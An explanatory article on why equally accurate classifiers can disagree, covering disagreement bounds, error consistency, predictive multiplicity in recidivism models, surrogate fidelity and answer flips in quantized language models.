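# Why equal accuracy between two classifiers does not imply agreement

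## What do accuracy and agreement measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for instance, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Two classifiers with the same accuracy may not be interchangeable, because they can be wrong on different inputs and so give different labels to many of the same inputs.

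For example, two filters, A and B, label each of ten emails yes (spam) or no. Five of the emails are spam. Wrong labels are in bold.

| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Filter A | yes | **yes** | yes | yes | **yes** | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Filter B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | **no** | no | **no** | no |

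Filter A is wrong on emails 2 and 5, and filter B is wrong on emails 7 and 9, so both get eight out of ten. But they give different answers on all four of those emails, so they disagree on 40 percent of the inputs, which nobody could work out from the two scores. They also make opposite kinds of error, since A puts two legitimate emails in the spam folder and B lets two spam emails through.

### Definitions

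Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a label as the answer part of an example. The word can also mean the answer a model gives, so "true label" is a clearer term for the correct one. A regression model returns a number, such as a house price, instead of a category. Agreement is harder to define for regression models because two predicted prices almost never match to the cent.

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known true labels. They keep these inputs out of training so that the classifier can't score well by memorising the answers. According to Google's introductory course, a test set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and should resemble the data as a whole.

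Accuracy, written a, is the fraction of answers that are correct. In Google's example, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80 percent. The error rate is e = 1 − a.

The disagreement rate D of two models is the share of inputs on which they give different labels, whatever the true label is. The agreement rate is 1 − D. Filters A and B each have a = 0.8 and e = 0.2, but their disagreement rate is 0.4 and their agreement rate is 0.6. Papers on interpretability often call the agreement rate "fidelity". A few call it "match accuracy", which can mislead because the rate does not depend on the true labels.

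Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define both quantities formally. Let X be an input drawn at random, Y its true label, and h and h′ two classifiers. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

- error rate of h = P( h(X) ≠ Y )
- disagreement rate of h and h′ = P( h(X) ≠ h′(X) )

Accuracy compares a model's predictions with the true label Y, while agreement compares two models' predictions with each other and does not involve Y. Two models can therefore agree perfectly and still have poor accuracy. For example, two filters that answer no to all ten emails agree on every email but are right on only five.

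Measuring accuracy requires true labels, which often take money or an expert's time to obtain, while measuring agreement requires only inputs that both models accept. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026), which defines agreement this way, cautions that the choice of inputs determines what kind of similarity the rate measures. Two email filters might agree on nearly all of a company's routine mail but disagree on newsletters, so a disagreement rate means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used.

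Accuracy is measured for a single model and disagreement for a pair of models, so ten models have ten accuracies and 45 disagreement rates. The ten accuracies do not determine the 45 disagreement rates.

### The four-cell table

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, work from a small table that sorts inputs by which of two classifiers gets them right. For filters A and B it looks like this:

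| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 6 | 2 |
| **A wrong** | 2 | 0 |

Both filters are right on six emails, only A is right on two, only B is right on two, and they are never both wrong. A's eight correct answers are the top row (6 + 2), and B's eight are the left-hand column (also 6 + 2). The both-right cell counts towards both scores, so the filters are equally accurate exactly when the only-A-right and only-B-right cells are the same size, whether that size is tiny or large.

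A flip is an input that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Each model has its own flip count, the number of flips it gets right. The gap between the models' accuracies is the difference between these two counts, divided by the number of inputs. When there are only two possible labels, the disagreement rate is the sum of the counts divided by the number of inputs. On a test set of 10,000 emails with two possible labels, the models would have equal accuracy if both counts were 3 or if both were 1,500, but they would disagree on 6 emails in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

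How many flips there are depends on the both-wrong cell. Its share of all inputs is the pair's shared errors, c. With ten emails and two mistakes per filter, only three arrangements are possible:

| Emails both get wrong | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs have matched accuracy, meaning equal or nearly equal accuracy on the same test set. The top row shows filters A and B, whose four disagreements are the most possible at this accuracy. In general, two classifiers with accuracy a can disagree on at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of the test set.

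Kuncheva and Whitaker draw a similar contrast with ensembles, groups of classifiers that vote on an answer. Their example has seven classifiers and 100 inputs. Each classifier is right on 60 of the inputs, so the group has 420 correct answers in every version of the example. In one version, the seven are identical and all fail on the same 40 inputs. In another, their mistakes are statistically independent, and in a third, they tend to fail on different inputs. Ensemble builders look for classifiers that make different mistakes because the members can then correct one another, but the same differences should worry anyone who treats two classifiers as interchangeable.

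Ordinary training can produce equally accurate classifiers that disagree. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), even models trained on the same dataset can differ often on typical inputs, because training involves chance. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

With more than two labels, the table needs an amendment because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, one might label a photograph of a cat "dog" while the other labels it "fox". D includes such cases, but the disagreement measure that Kuncheva and Whitaker use leaves them out because it counts only flips, where exactly one model is right. With yes/no labels, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so the two measures are equal.

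Scoring spam and legitimate mail separately would reveal the difference between A and B, since one filter errs on legitimate mail and the other on spam. But those separate scores would match if A were wrong on emails 1 and 2 and B on emails 3 and 5, because each filter would then miss one spam email and flag one legitimate email. The filters would still disagree on four emails out of ten. Similarly, two diagnostic tests may detect the same share of sick patients and clear the same share of healthy ones, yet flag different people.

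Complete agreement between two models does imply equal accuracy. If they disagree on 3 percent of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most 3 percentage points, because only those inputs can contribute to the difference.

### Originals and stand-ins

The disagreement between A and B may matter little to someone who only wants to block spam, but it matters a great deal to someone who studies B to learn about A. The original is the trained model that someone wants to understand, typically a neural network, whose outputs depend on many numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. A stand-in, also called a surrogate, proxy or replacement model, is a simpler or more readable model that people study in its place. What a reader learns about how the stand-in treats an input can apply to the original only if the original gives that input the same label. Suppose A is a neural network and B is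 a page of readable rules with the same accuracy. An auditor who reads B will find rules that let too much spam through and will report that the network is too lenient, when it is actually too strict. A and B disagree on four emails out of ten, and for those emails the auditor would be explaining a label that the network didn't give.

Researchers have distinguished accuracy from agreement for decades. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented an algorithm that queries a network and uses its outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. They reported the tree's accuracy on the test set and, separately, its fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and network agreed. In one task, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the network's accuracy was 90.6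 percent, the tree's was 87.6 percent and their agreement was 85.7 percent. With two labels, these three figures determine all four cells of the table. Only the network was right on nearly 9 percent of examples, only the tree was right on nearly 6 percent, and both were wrong on just under 4 percent. The accuracies differed by 3 points, but the two models disagreed on more than 14 percent of examples.

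A stand-in can also be a large model that is open to inspection. Companies that sell access to closed language models seldom let outsiders see the internals, so academic groups study open models and hope that their findings transfer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surrogate Fidelity* that researchers should measure this transfer directly but rarely do. To test output agreement more finely than by counting matching labels, they correlate the two models' log-odds, which measure how strongly a model favours one answer over another.

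People confuse accuracy and agreement partly because both use the same formula. The agreement rate is accuracy calculated with the original's answers in place of the true labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists accuracy among the standard measures for comparing a stand-in's outputs with the original's. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use separate names. Performance degradation is the original's accuracy minus the stand-in's, divided by the average of the two accuracies. Surrogate fidelity is the share of matching predictions. With A as the original and B as the stand-in, the degradation is zero and the fidelity is 0.6.

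Which of these numbers matters depends on the purpose. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, distinguished using a network to obtain good rules from obtaining rules that describe the network. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, applies the argument to current work on explainable AI. If the readable model will replace the original, it should be optimised for accuracy, and how well it copies the original doesn't matter. If the original will stay in use and the readable model is there to explain it, the readable model should be optimised for fidelity, and accuracy is a misleading measure. Bewley sees no sensible compromise, because the two aims conflict on every input that the original gets wrong. On those inputs, the readable model can't match both the original and the correct answer. For example, filter A marks Email 2 as spam although it is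 legitimate, so a readable model that copies A correctly also marks it as spam and is less accurate as a result.

A model can closely imitate another and still be much less accurate, as a regression example in *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows. The example uses R², which is roughly the share of the variation in a quantity that a model's predictions account for. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78. Eshbaugh then trained a second linear model to imitate the network. Its R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, lower than the first linear model's.

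A stand-in can also do better than its original. Bewley counts this as a bad result for anyone trying to understand the original, because it can hide that model's limitations, and people will go on using that model.

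## How often can two equally accurate classifiers disagree?

Two classifiers with accuracy a can disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of inputs, which is twice their error rate. Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time can therefore disagree on up to 20 percent of inputs. The limit holds because they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong.

### Deriving the bound

Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong on a share e of the inputs, so the share with at least one mistake is at most e + e. It is smaller if some mistakes fall on the same inputs, because the sum counts those inputs twice. Subtracting the shared errors, c, once corrects for this:

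D ≤ 2e − c ≤ 2e = 2(1 − a)

The bound holds for any kind of classifier, any number of labels and any training data, but only if both accuracies are measured on the same inputs. If one filter scored 99 percent on one company's mail and another scored 99 percent on a different company's mail, the two could disagree on most of either company's mail.

With only two labels, D has an exact value, because the models disagree only on the flips in the four-cell table. Each model makes e − c of its mistakes alone, so

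D = 2(e − c)

Suppose two models each assign one of two possible labels to 1,000 inputs, and each is right on 900. Each model makes 100 mistakes, and the number of disagreements depends on how many of those mistakes are on the same inputs.

| Mistakes both make | Only first wrong | Only second wrong | Both right | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 200 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 80 |
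| 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Each additional mistake that the two models share reduces their disagreements by two, because each model then makes one fewer mistake that the other avoids. A results table would show 90 percent accuracy for both models in all three pairs.

In the middle row, the models differ on 80 inputs and each is right on 40 of them. Choosing between their answers on those 80 by tossing a coin would be as accurate, on average, as always using the same model's answer.

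Rearranging the equation gives the shared errors, c = e − D/2. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves this relation for averages over all pairs in an ensemble. It also shows that the error rate of a vote among the classifiers is at most four times the average of c over those pairs. Estimating D takes no true labels, so a developer can use plentiful unlabelled inputs for D and save the scarce labelled ones for e.

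### Reaching the ceiling

Two classifiers reach the ceiling of 2(1 − a) when they share no errors. For example, if one model mislabels only the first 100 of the 1,000 inputs and the other mislabels only the next 100, both have 90 percent accuracy and they disagree on 200 inputs. Because such a pair is possible, no one can prove a lower ceiling from the accuracies alone.

Every pair in a group of classifiers can disagree as much as their accuracy allows. Masegosa and colleagues describe a group in which each member is wrong on a separate part of the inputs. If there are five members and each is wrong on its own fifth, all have 80 percent accuracy and every pair disagrees on 40 percent of the inputs. A majority vote among them is never wrong, since only one member errs on any input. Such a group can have at most five members at 80 percent accuracy and ten at 90 percent, because any additional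 classifier would have to share errors with an existing member.

Two classifiers with accuracy a can reach the disagreement ceiling of 2(1 − a) only if they are never wrong on the same input, which is possible only when a is at least one half. Classifiers that are each wrong on 30 percent of inputs can meet this condition. If each is wrong on 70 percent, however, their error rates add up to 140 percent, so both must be wrong on at least 40 percent of inputs.

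With two labels and accuracy a below one half, the classifiers can disagree on at most a fraction 2a of inputs. Reversing every answer from two classifiers with 30 percent accuracy produces two with 70 percent accuracy. The reversed classifiers disagree on the same inputs as the originals, because reversing both answers doesn't change whether they match. The maximum disagreement is therefore 60 percent of inputs at either accuracy.

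With three or more labels, two classifiers that are each right less than half of the time can disagree on every input. If both are 30 percent accurate, they could be right on entirely different inputs. Both would then be wrong on the remaining 40 percent, where they could still disagree because there are at least two wrong labels to choose from. Accuracy below one half is worse than guessing between two equally common labels, but it does occur in tasks with hundreds of labels, where it can be respectable.

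### More than two labels

The possibility of being wrong in different ways adds a term to the exact formula. Let w be the share of inputs on which both models are wrong and give different labels. Then

D = 2(e − c) + w

The first part counts flips, as before, and w counts the disagreements between two wrong answers. Because w is part of c, it lies between 0 and c, so D lies between 2(e − c) and 2e − c. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 60 shared mistakes, the models would disagree on 80 inputs if they always made the same wrong choice and on 140 if they never did. Extra labels don't raise the ceiling when a is at least one half, because two mistakes on the same input produce at most one disagreement, while mistakes on separate inputs would produce two.

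The size of w depends on how tempting particular wrong answers are. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) expect it to be limited in image recognition, because a reasonable model that misreads a photograph of a dog will probably name another animal rather than a car or an aeroplane. They therefore assume that half of w, averaged over pairs, is at most a small multiple of the average error rate. Language models also tend to converge on the same wrong answers, but w is still far from zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on HELM, a public collection of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. At that rate, the models would differ on 24 of 60 shared mistakes, bringing the total to 104 disagreements instead of 80.

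### Unequal accuracies

Real models seldom have exactly the same accuracy. The same reasoning covers two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and error rates e₁ and e₂:

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ D ≤ e₁ + e₂

The upper limit on disagreement is still the sum of the two error rates, and the lower limit is the difference between the accuracies. Craven and Shavlik's network and decision tree disagreed on 14.3 percent of examples, but could have disagreed on as few as 3 percent or as many as 21.8 percent.

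Both limits follow from the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. Each model's answers to the whole test set can be treated as a point, and the true labels as a third point. The distance between two points is the share of inputs on which they differ. The first model is then at distance e₁ from the truth, the second is at distance e₂, and the two models are at distance D from each other. The route from one model to the other through the truth has length e₁ + e₂, so D is at most e₁ + e₂. The route from the first model to the truth through the second has length D + e₂, so e₁ is at most D + e₂, which means D is at least e₁ − e₂. Swapping the models shows that D is also at least e₂ − e₁.

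In this picture, two models with equal accuracy are two points at the same distance from the truth, but they may be close together or on opposite sides of it. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) defines the difference in error rates separately from disagreement and calls this difference a pseudo-distance. The "pseudo" is apt because the difference can be zero for two different classifiers.

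Bax and Kooti (2016), in *Ensemble Validation*, use the inequality in reverse, to infer accuracy from disagreement. Developers often hold back some labelled data to test a model, then train a final version on all the data, which leaves none to test that version. Its error rate is at most the tested version's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If the tested version is wrong on 8 percent of inputs and the final one disagrees with it on 3 percent, the final one is wrong on at most 11 percent. If we know only that two classifiers have the same error rate e, their disagreement rate D can be anywhere from 0 to 2e.

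The width of that range makes raw disagreement rates hard to compare. A rate of 10 percent is the maximum for two models with 95 percent accuracy but only a sixth of the maximum at 70 percent. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a correction that Klabunde and Lemmerich used. It rescales D so that 0 stands for the least disagreement possible at the given error rates and 1 for the most:

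(D − D_min) / (D_max − D_min), where D_min = |e₁ − e₂| and D_max = min(e₁ + e₂, 1)

For Craven and Shavlik's pair, the result is 0.60. The cap of 1 in D_max is correct for three or more labels. With two labels, it is too high for weak models whose error rates add up to more than 1. Their true maximum disagreement is a₁ + a₂.

### Independent errors

The ceiling may sound like a freak case in which two models take care never to fail together. At high accuracy, however, they come close to it without any such care. Errors are independent if learning that one model is wrong on an input does not change the chance that the other is wrong on it. Both are then wrong on a share e × e of inputs. For two labels this gives

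D = 2(e − e²) = 2a(1 − a)

You get the same value by adding the chance that only the first is right, a(1 − a), to the chance that only the second is right, also a(1 − a). In the example with 1,000 inputs, two models with independent errors would share about 10 of the 100 mistakes each makes and disagree on about 180 inputs, out of a possible 200.

| Accuracy of both models | Ceiling, 2(1 − a) | Independent errors, 2a(1 − a) |
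|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.98% |

Dividing the last column by the middle one gives a, so independent errors produce a fraction a of the greatest possible disagreement, from 70 percent at the top of the table to 99 percent at the bottom. When mistakes are rare, they hardly ever coincide by chance. If two highly accurate models disagree much less than the maximum, they must share many mistakes for some reason other than chance. With more than two labels, independent errors can produce slightly more disagreement than the table shows, by at most e², or one percentage point at 90 percent accuracy.

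Two very accurate models can't disagree often, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes. If both are 99 percent accurate, they must agree on at least 98 percent of inputs. But the remaining 2 percent may be the part that matters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 emails are spam. A filter that never flags anything makes 100 mistakes. Another filter that flags all the spam along with 100 legitimate emails also makes 100 mistakes. Both are 99 percent accurate and they disagree on only 200 emails, but those 200 include all the spam.

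When there are two labels and a developer trains two models separately by the same method, changing only the random choices, the models will on average disagree no more than they would if their errors were independent. This follows from a step in Masegosa and colleagues' proof. For each input, let W be the share of all models the method could produce that get that input wrong. The average of W over the inputs is the average error rate e. The chance that both models get a given input wrong is W², so their expected shared error is the average of W². The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the expected shared error is at least e², and the expected disagreement is at most 2e(1 − e).

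The two are equal only if every input is equally hard. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the same fraction of the classifiers is wrong on every input. If that fraction is 10 percent, two of the classifiers disagree on 18 percent of inputs on average. Suppose instead that four fifths of the inputs are so easy that every model gets them right, and half of the models get each of the rest wrong. The average error rate is still 10 percent, but the expected disagreement falls to 10 percent, because two models can disagree only on the harder fifth of the inputs and do so on half of those on average. If every model were wrong on the same tenth of the inputs and right on the rest, there would be no disagreement.

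Theisen and colleagues measure this with the disagreement-error ratio, the average disagreement rate divided by the average error rate. For two labels and equal accuracies, a pair's ratio is 2(1 − c/e). It reaches its maximum of 2 when the models share no mistakes, equals 2a when their errors are independent, and falls below 1 when they share more than half of their mistakes. The three cases above have ratios of 1.8, 1 and 0. In their experiments, voting brought large gains when the ratio was above 1 and much smaller gains when it was below 1.

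### Searching for the model that disagrees most

Random retraining will thus rarely produce a pair near the ceiling if some inputs are much harder than others. A deliberate search might. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, carried one out. They start from a baseline, the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training data among all classifiers of a given type. Its competitors are the classifiers of that type whose error rate is higher by at most a tolerance, ε. Discrepancy is the largest disagreement rate between the baseline and any one competitor. They prove that

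discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the baseline) + ε

Their proof uses the triangle inequality. A competitor's error rate is at most e + ε, and adding the baseline's error rate e gives 2e + ε. When ε = 0, this is the earlier bound 2(1 − a). Marx and colleagues conclude that a less accurate baseline allows more conflicting predictions, so researchers should measure discrepancy from the best baseline they can get.

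They also give a small example that meets the bound exactly. It has 100 data points with two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and 25 points for each combination. The true label is yes when exactly one feature is present. The classifiers are linear, which means they add up weighted features and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. On a plot, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and a linear classifier answers yes on one side of a straight line. No straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two, so every linear classifier gets at least one corner wrong. The best ones get exactly one wrong, and there is one such classifier for each corner. Wrong labels are in bold.

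| Features | Points | True label | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| 0, 1 | 25 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| 1, 0 | 25 | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 25 | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

All four classifiers have 75 percent accuracy, and no linear classifier can do better, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one of the four over another. Any two of them disagree on exactly 50 of the 100 points, which is the maximum possible at that accuracy, since 2(1 − 0.75) = 0.5.

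On each of the 100 points, at least one of the four classifiers disagrees with the others. Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of inputs on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline, and here it is 100 percent. Ambiguity can exceed the ceiling of 2e + ε because different competitors can contradict the baseline on different inputs.

Marx and colleagues then used real data on recidivism, mainly the COMPAS dataset that the news organisation ProPublica had used in 2016. The task is to use 18 features, such as age group and number of prior offences, to predict whether a person will be rearrested. They repeated records of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, and trained on 80 percent of the data. To find the competitor with the greatest disagreement, they used integer programming, a technique that searches all linear classifiers systematically and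 can prove that no competitor disagrees more. If the solver runs out of time, the model it has found still gives a minimum value for the discrepancy.

They report that a competing model only 1 percent less accurate than the baseline changes over 17 percent of the predictions. For the competing model whose weights they print, the figures are:

| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the baseline | 32.7% | 33.4% |
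| Error rate of the competing model | 33.6% | 34.5% |
| Disagreement rate | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Ceiling, e₁ + e₂ | 66.3% | 67.9% |

On Klabunde and Lemmerich's scale, the training disagreement is 0.24, or about a quarter of what the error rates allow. This is well below the 0.60 for Craven and Shavlik's pair, although the raw disagreement rate is higher here. Independent errors would have produced disagreement on about 44 percent of the records. Because there are only two labels, the remaining cells of the four-cell table follow from the training figures. Both models are wrong on nearly 25 percent of the records, only the baseline is wrong on 8 percent, and only the competing model is wrong on just under 9 percent. When the two models disagree, the baseline is right 53 percent of the time.

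So the bound is a poor forecast for these data, because even a search designed to maximise disagreement found far less, at least among linear classifiers with the same 18 features. But 17 percent is still a lot of people to receive a different prediction when accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The two models also weight the features differently. In the baseline, a misdemeanour charge has a weight of −0.2 and being 46 or older has a weight of −16.4. In the competing model, the weights are −7.5 and −7.8. Someone who read only the baseline would conclude that the type of charge hardly counts, although in the competing model it counts about as much as being 46 or older.

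A third model has the same error rates as the baseline to one decimal place and agrees with it for almost everyone, but it reverses the prediction for one particular person, whom the baseline expects to be rearrested. Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse the prediction for each person in the training data, and they found one within the 1 percent tolerance for 44 percent of them. Across eight recidivism datasets, this ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, it affected 72.9 percent of African Americans and 37.2 percent of white people.

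Less thorough searches find less disagreement. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear classifiers with standard software, varying only the settings that penalise large weights, the discrepancy on the COMPAS data was 7 percent, compared with 17 percent in the more thorough search, and the ambiguity was 10 percent, compared with 44. A developer who retrains a model a few times and sees little disagreement may therefore have missed an equally good model that disagrees much more. Most of these figures come from training data and all of them from linear models, but Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, report similar rates on validation data. Classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5 percent disagreed on between 10.64 and 28.81 percent of inputs, depending on the dataset.

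## How often do equally accurate models disagree in practice?

Equally accurate models usually disagree on far fewer inputs than the maximum of 2(1 − a), where a is their accuracy, and on fewer than they would if their errors were independent. But their disagreement is rarely close to zero. A compressed copy of a language model can have exactly the same accuracy as the original and still answer 6 percent of two-option questions differently. A neural network trained to imitate another of the same design can differ from it on 23 percent of test images.

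### Error consistency

Comparing such pairs takes a measure that allows for accuracy. Klabunde and Lemmerich's scale compares a pair's disagreement with the least and the most that its error rates permit. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares it with chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how well two people's ratings match:

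κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of inputs on which the two models are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is that share if their errors were independent, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). κ is 1 if the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their successes and failures coincide as often as chance would produce, and negative if they coincide less often.

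The formula is simpler when both models have accuracy a. The expected share is then a² + (1 − a)², which equals 1 − 2a(1 − a), so the denominator is 2a(1 − a). With two labels, models disagree only on flips, so the observed share is 1 − D. Substituting gives

κ = 1 − D / (2a(1 − a))

The fraction is the actual disagreement divided by the disagreement that independent errors would produce, so a κ of 0.8 means that two equally accurate models disagree one fifth as often as they would if their errors were independent. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs and 90 percent accuracy, κ is −0.11 for the pair that shares no mistakes, 0.56 for the pair that shares 60, and 1 for the pair that shares all 100.

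When two models with the same accuracy a never fail on the same input, their disagreement is at its ceiling and κ equals −(1 − a)/a, which is close to zero for accurate models. At 99 percent accuracy it is −0.01, barely different from the value of 0 expected when errors are independent. κ is also unstable at that accuracy. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, independent errors would produce only about 20 flips, so each extra flip lowers κ by 0.05.

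With more than two labels, the share of flips has to replace D in the formula, because κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer a model gives. Two models count as consistent even when one labels a cat "dog" and the other labels it "fox".

### Image networks and people

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition. They had both classify the same images. The 16 networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

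On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96 percent of the time. This leaves few errors to compare, so most of the analysis concerns altered images. One set reduces objects to line drawings and another to black silhouettes. A third, the cue-conflict set, gives an object from one category the texture of another, and only the shape's category counts as correct.

On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and another network, CORnet-S. The developers of CORnet-S built it to resemble the primate visual system, and it led a benchmark for predicting the activity of real neurons. Yet its κ with people was also 0.07, slightly below that of AlexNet, a 2012 network.

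ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were each right on 18 percent of the cue-conflict images. Both rely mainly on texture, so they do badly on this set. κ and the accuracies imply that exactly one of them was right on about 8.5 percent of the images. That figure would have been 30 percent if their errors were independent, and it could have been at most 36 percent. Their errors overlapped strongly, but each network still missed nearly a quarter of the images that the other got right. They may also have chosen different wrong categories for images that both missed.

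The highest κ that Geirhos and colleagues found was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings. These networks come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. Because their accuracies differed (24 and 20 percent), some flips were unavoidable, and κ could not have exceeded 0.88.

People with similar accuracy differ more from one another than these networks do. The ten observers averaged 78 percent on the cue-conflict images. If two people each had that accuracy and the κ between them was 0.33, exactly one of them would be right on 23 percent of the images.

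More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings, and on ordinary photographs their errors were less human-like. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used silhouettes again to test 45 models, including large commercial ones. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those were as consistent with humans (measured by κ) as humans were with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency of the four. For the other thirty, the median κ was 78 percent of the human level. The test had only 80 images, so the estimates for individual models are rough, but the general pattern does not depend on any one model.

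### Language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, but not often enough to be interchangeable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 was therefore right on only 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

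However, on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. So on at least 7.9 percent of the questions, the best model was wrong and another model was right.

The overlap also varies greatly from pair to pair, so an average over many pairs is a poor guide to any particular one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examines four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each model answered every question five times. Among pairings of answers in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent, depending on the pair of models.

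### Compressed copies of a model

A compressed model and its original should agree more than most pairs of equally accurate models, since one is made from the other. Developers often compress language models by quantization, which stores numbers such as the model's weights in fewer bits so the model needs less memory to run. They usually check the compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's on standard tests.

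Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also counted flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared five 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, ranging from 6 to 70 billion parameters, with versions made by six quantization methods. The seven main tasks included school science questions, sentence completion and general knowledge. Accuracy mostly changed by 2 percentage points or less, while flips often reached 5 percent or more.

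The table shows their figures for the smallest Llama 2 model. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge and has two options per question. MMLU has exam-style questions with four options. The original model answered 77.2 percent of PIQA questions and 47.2 percent of MMLU questions correctly. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and the other columns are percentages of all questions.

| Quantization method | PIQA, change in accuracy | PIQA, flips | MMLU, change in accuracy | MMLU, flips | MMLU, all changed answers |
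|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BnB, 8-bit | +0.16 | 2.88 | −0.30 | 4.15 | 6.44 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.05 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.80 | −2.36 | 13.62 | 20.93 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.00 | 4.87 | −0.58 | 8.26 | 12.53 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.70 | 4.73 | −0.62 | 7.50 | 11.93 |
| BnB, 4-bit | 0.00 | 6.09 | −1.51 | 10.65 | 16.63 |

Three of the compression methods left accuracy on PIQA unchanged to two decimal places but changed 3.80, 4.87 and 6.09 percent of the answers. In the 6.09 percent case, about 3 percent of answers went from right to wrong and another 3 percent from wrong to right. Two models with this accuracy can disagree on at most 46 percent of answers, and κ in this case is 0.83, so the compressed model still agrees with its original much more than it would with an unrelated model.

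On MMLU, a model can also switch from one wrong option to another, so the disagreement rate is in the last column, which counts both flips and these switches. The 4-bit BnB version had a disagreement rate of 16.6 percent, of which 10.7 points were flips and 6 points were switches between wrong answers. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

The 8-bit GPTQ version changed less than 1 percent of answers on either task, so compression does not always have this effect. Larger models and easier tasks generally had fewer flips. Flips also appeared with other kinds of compression. As Dutta and colleagues removed more weights from a model, its accuracy on MMLU barely changed at first, but the number of flips increased steadily.

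The flips nearly cancel out, even though a right answer on a four-option question can become wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. A small disturbance from compression can swap the two choices only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers are more likely to change.

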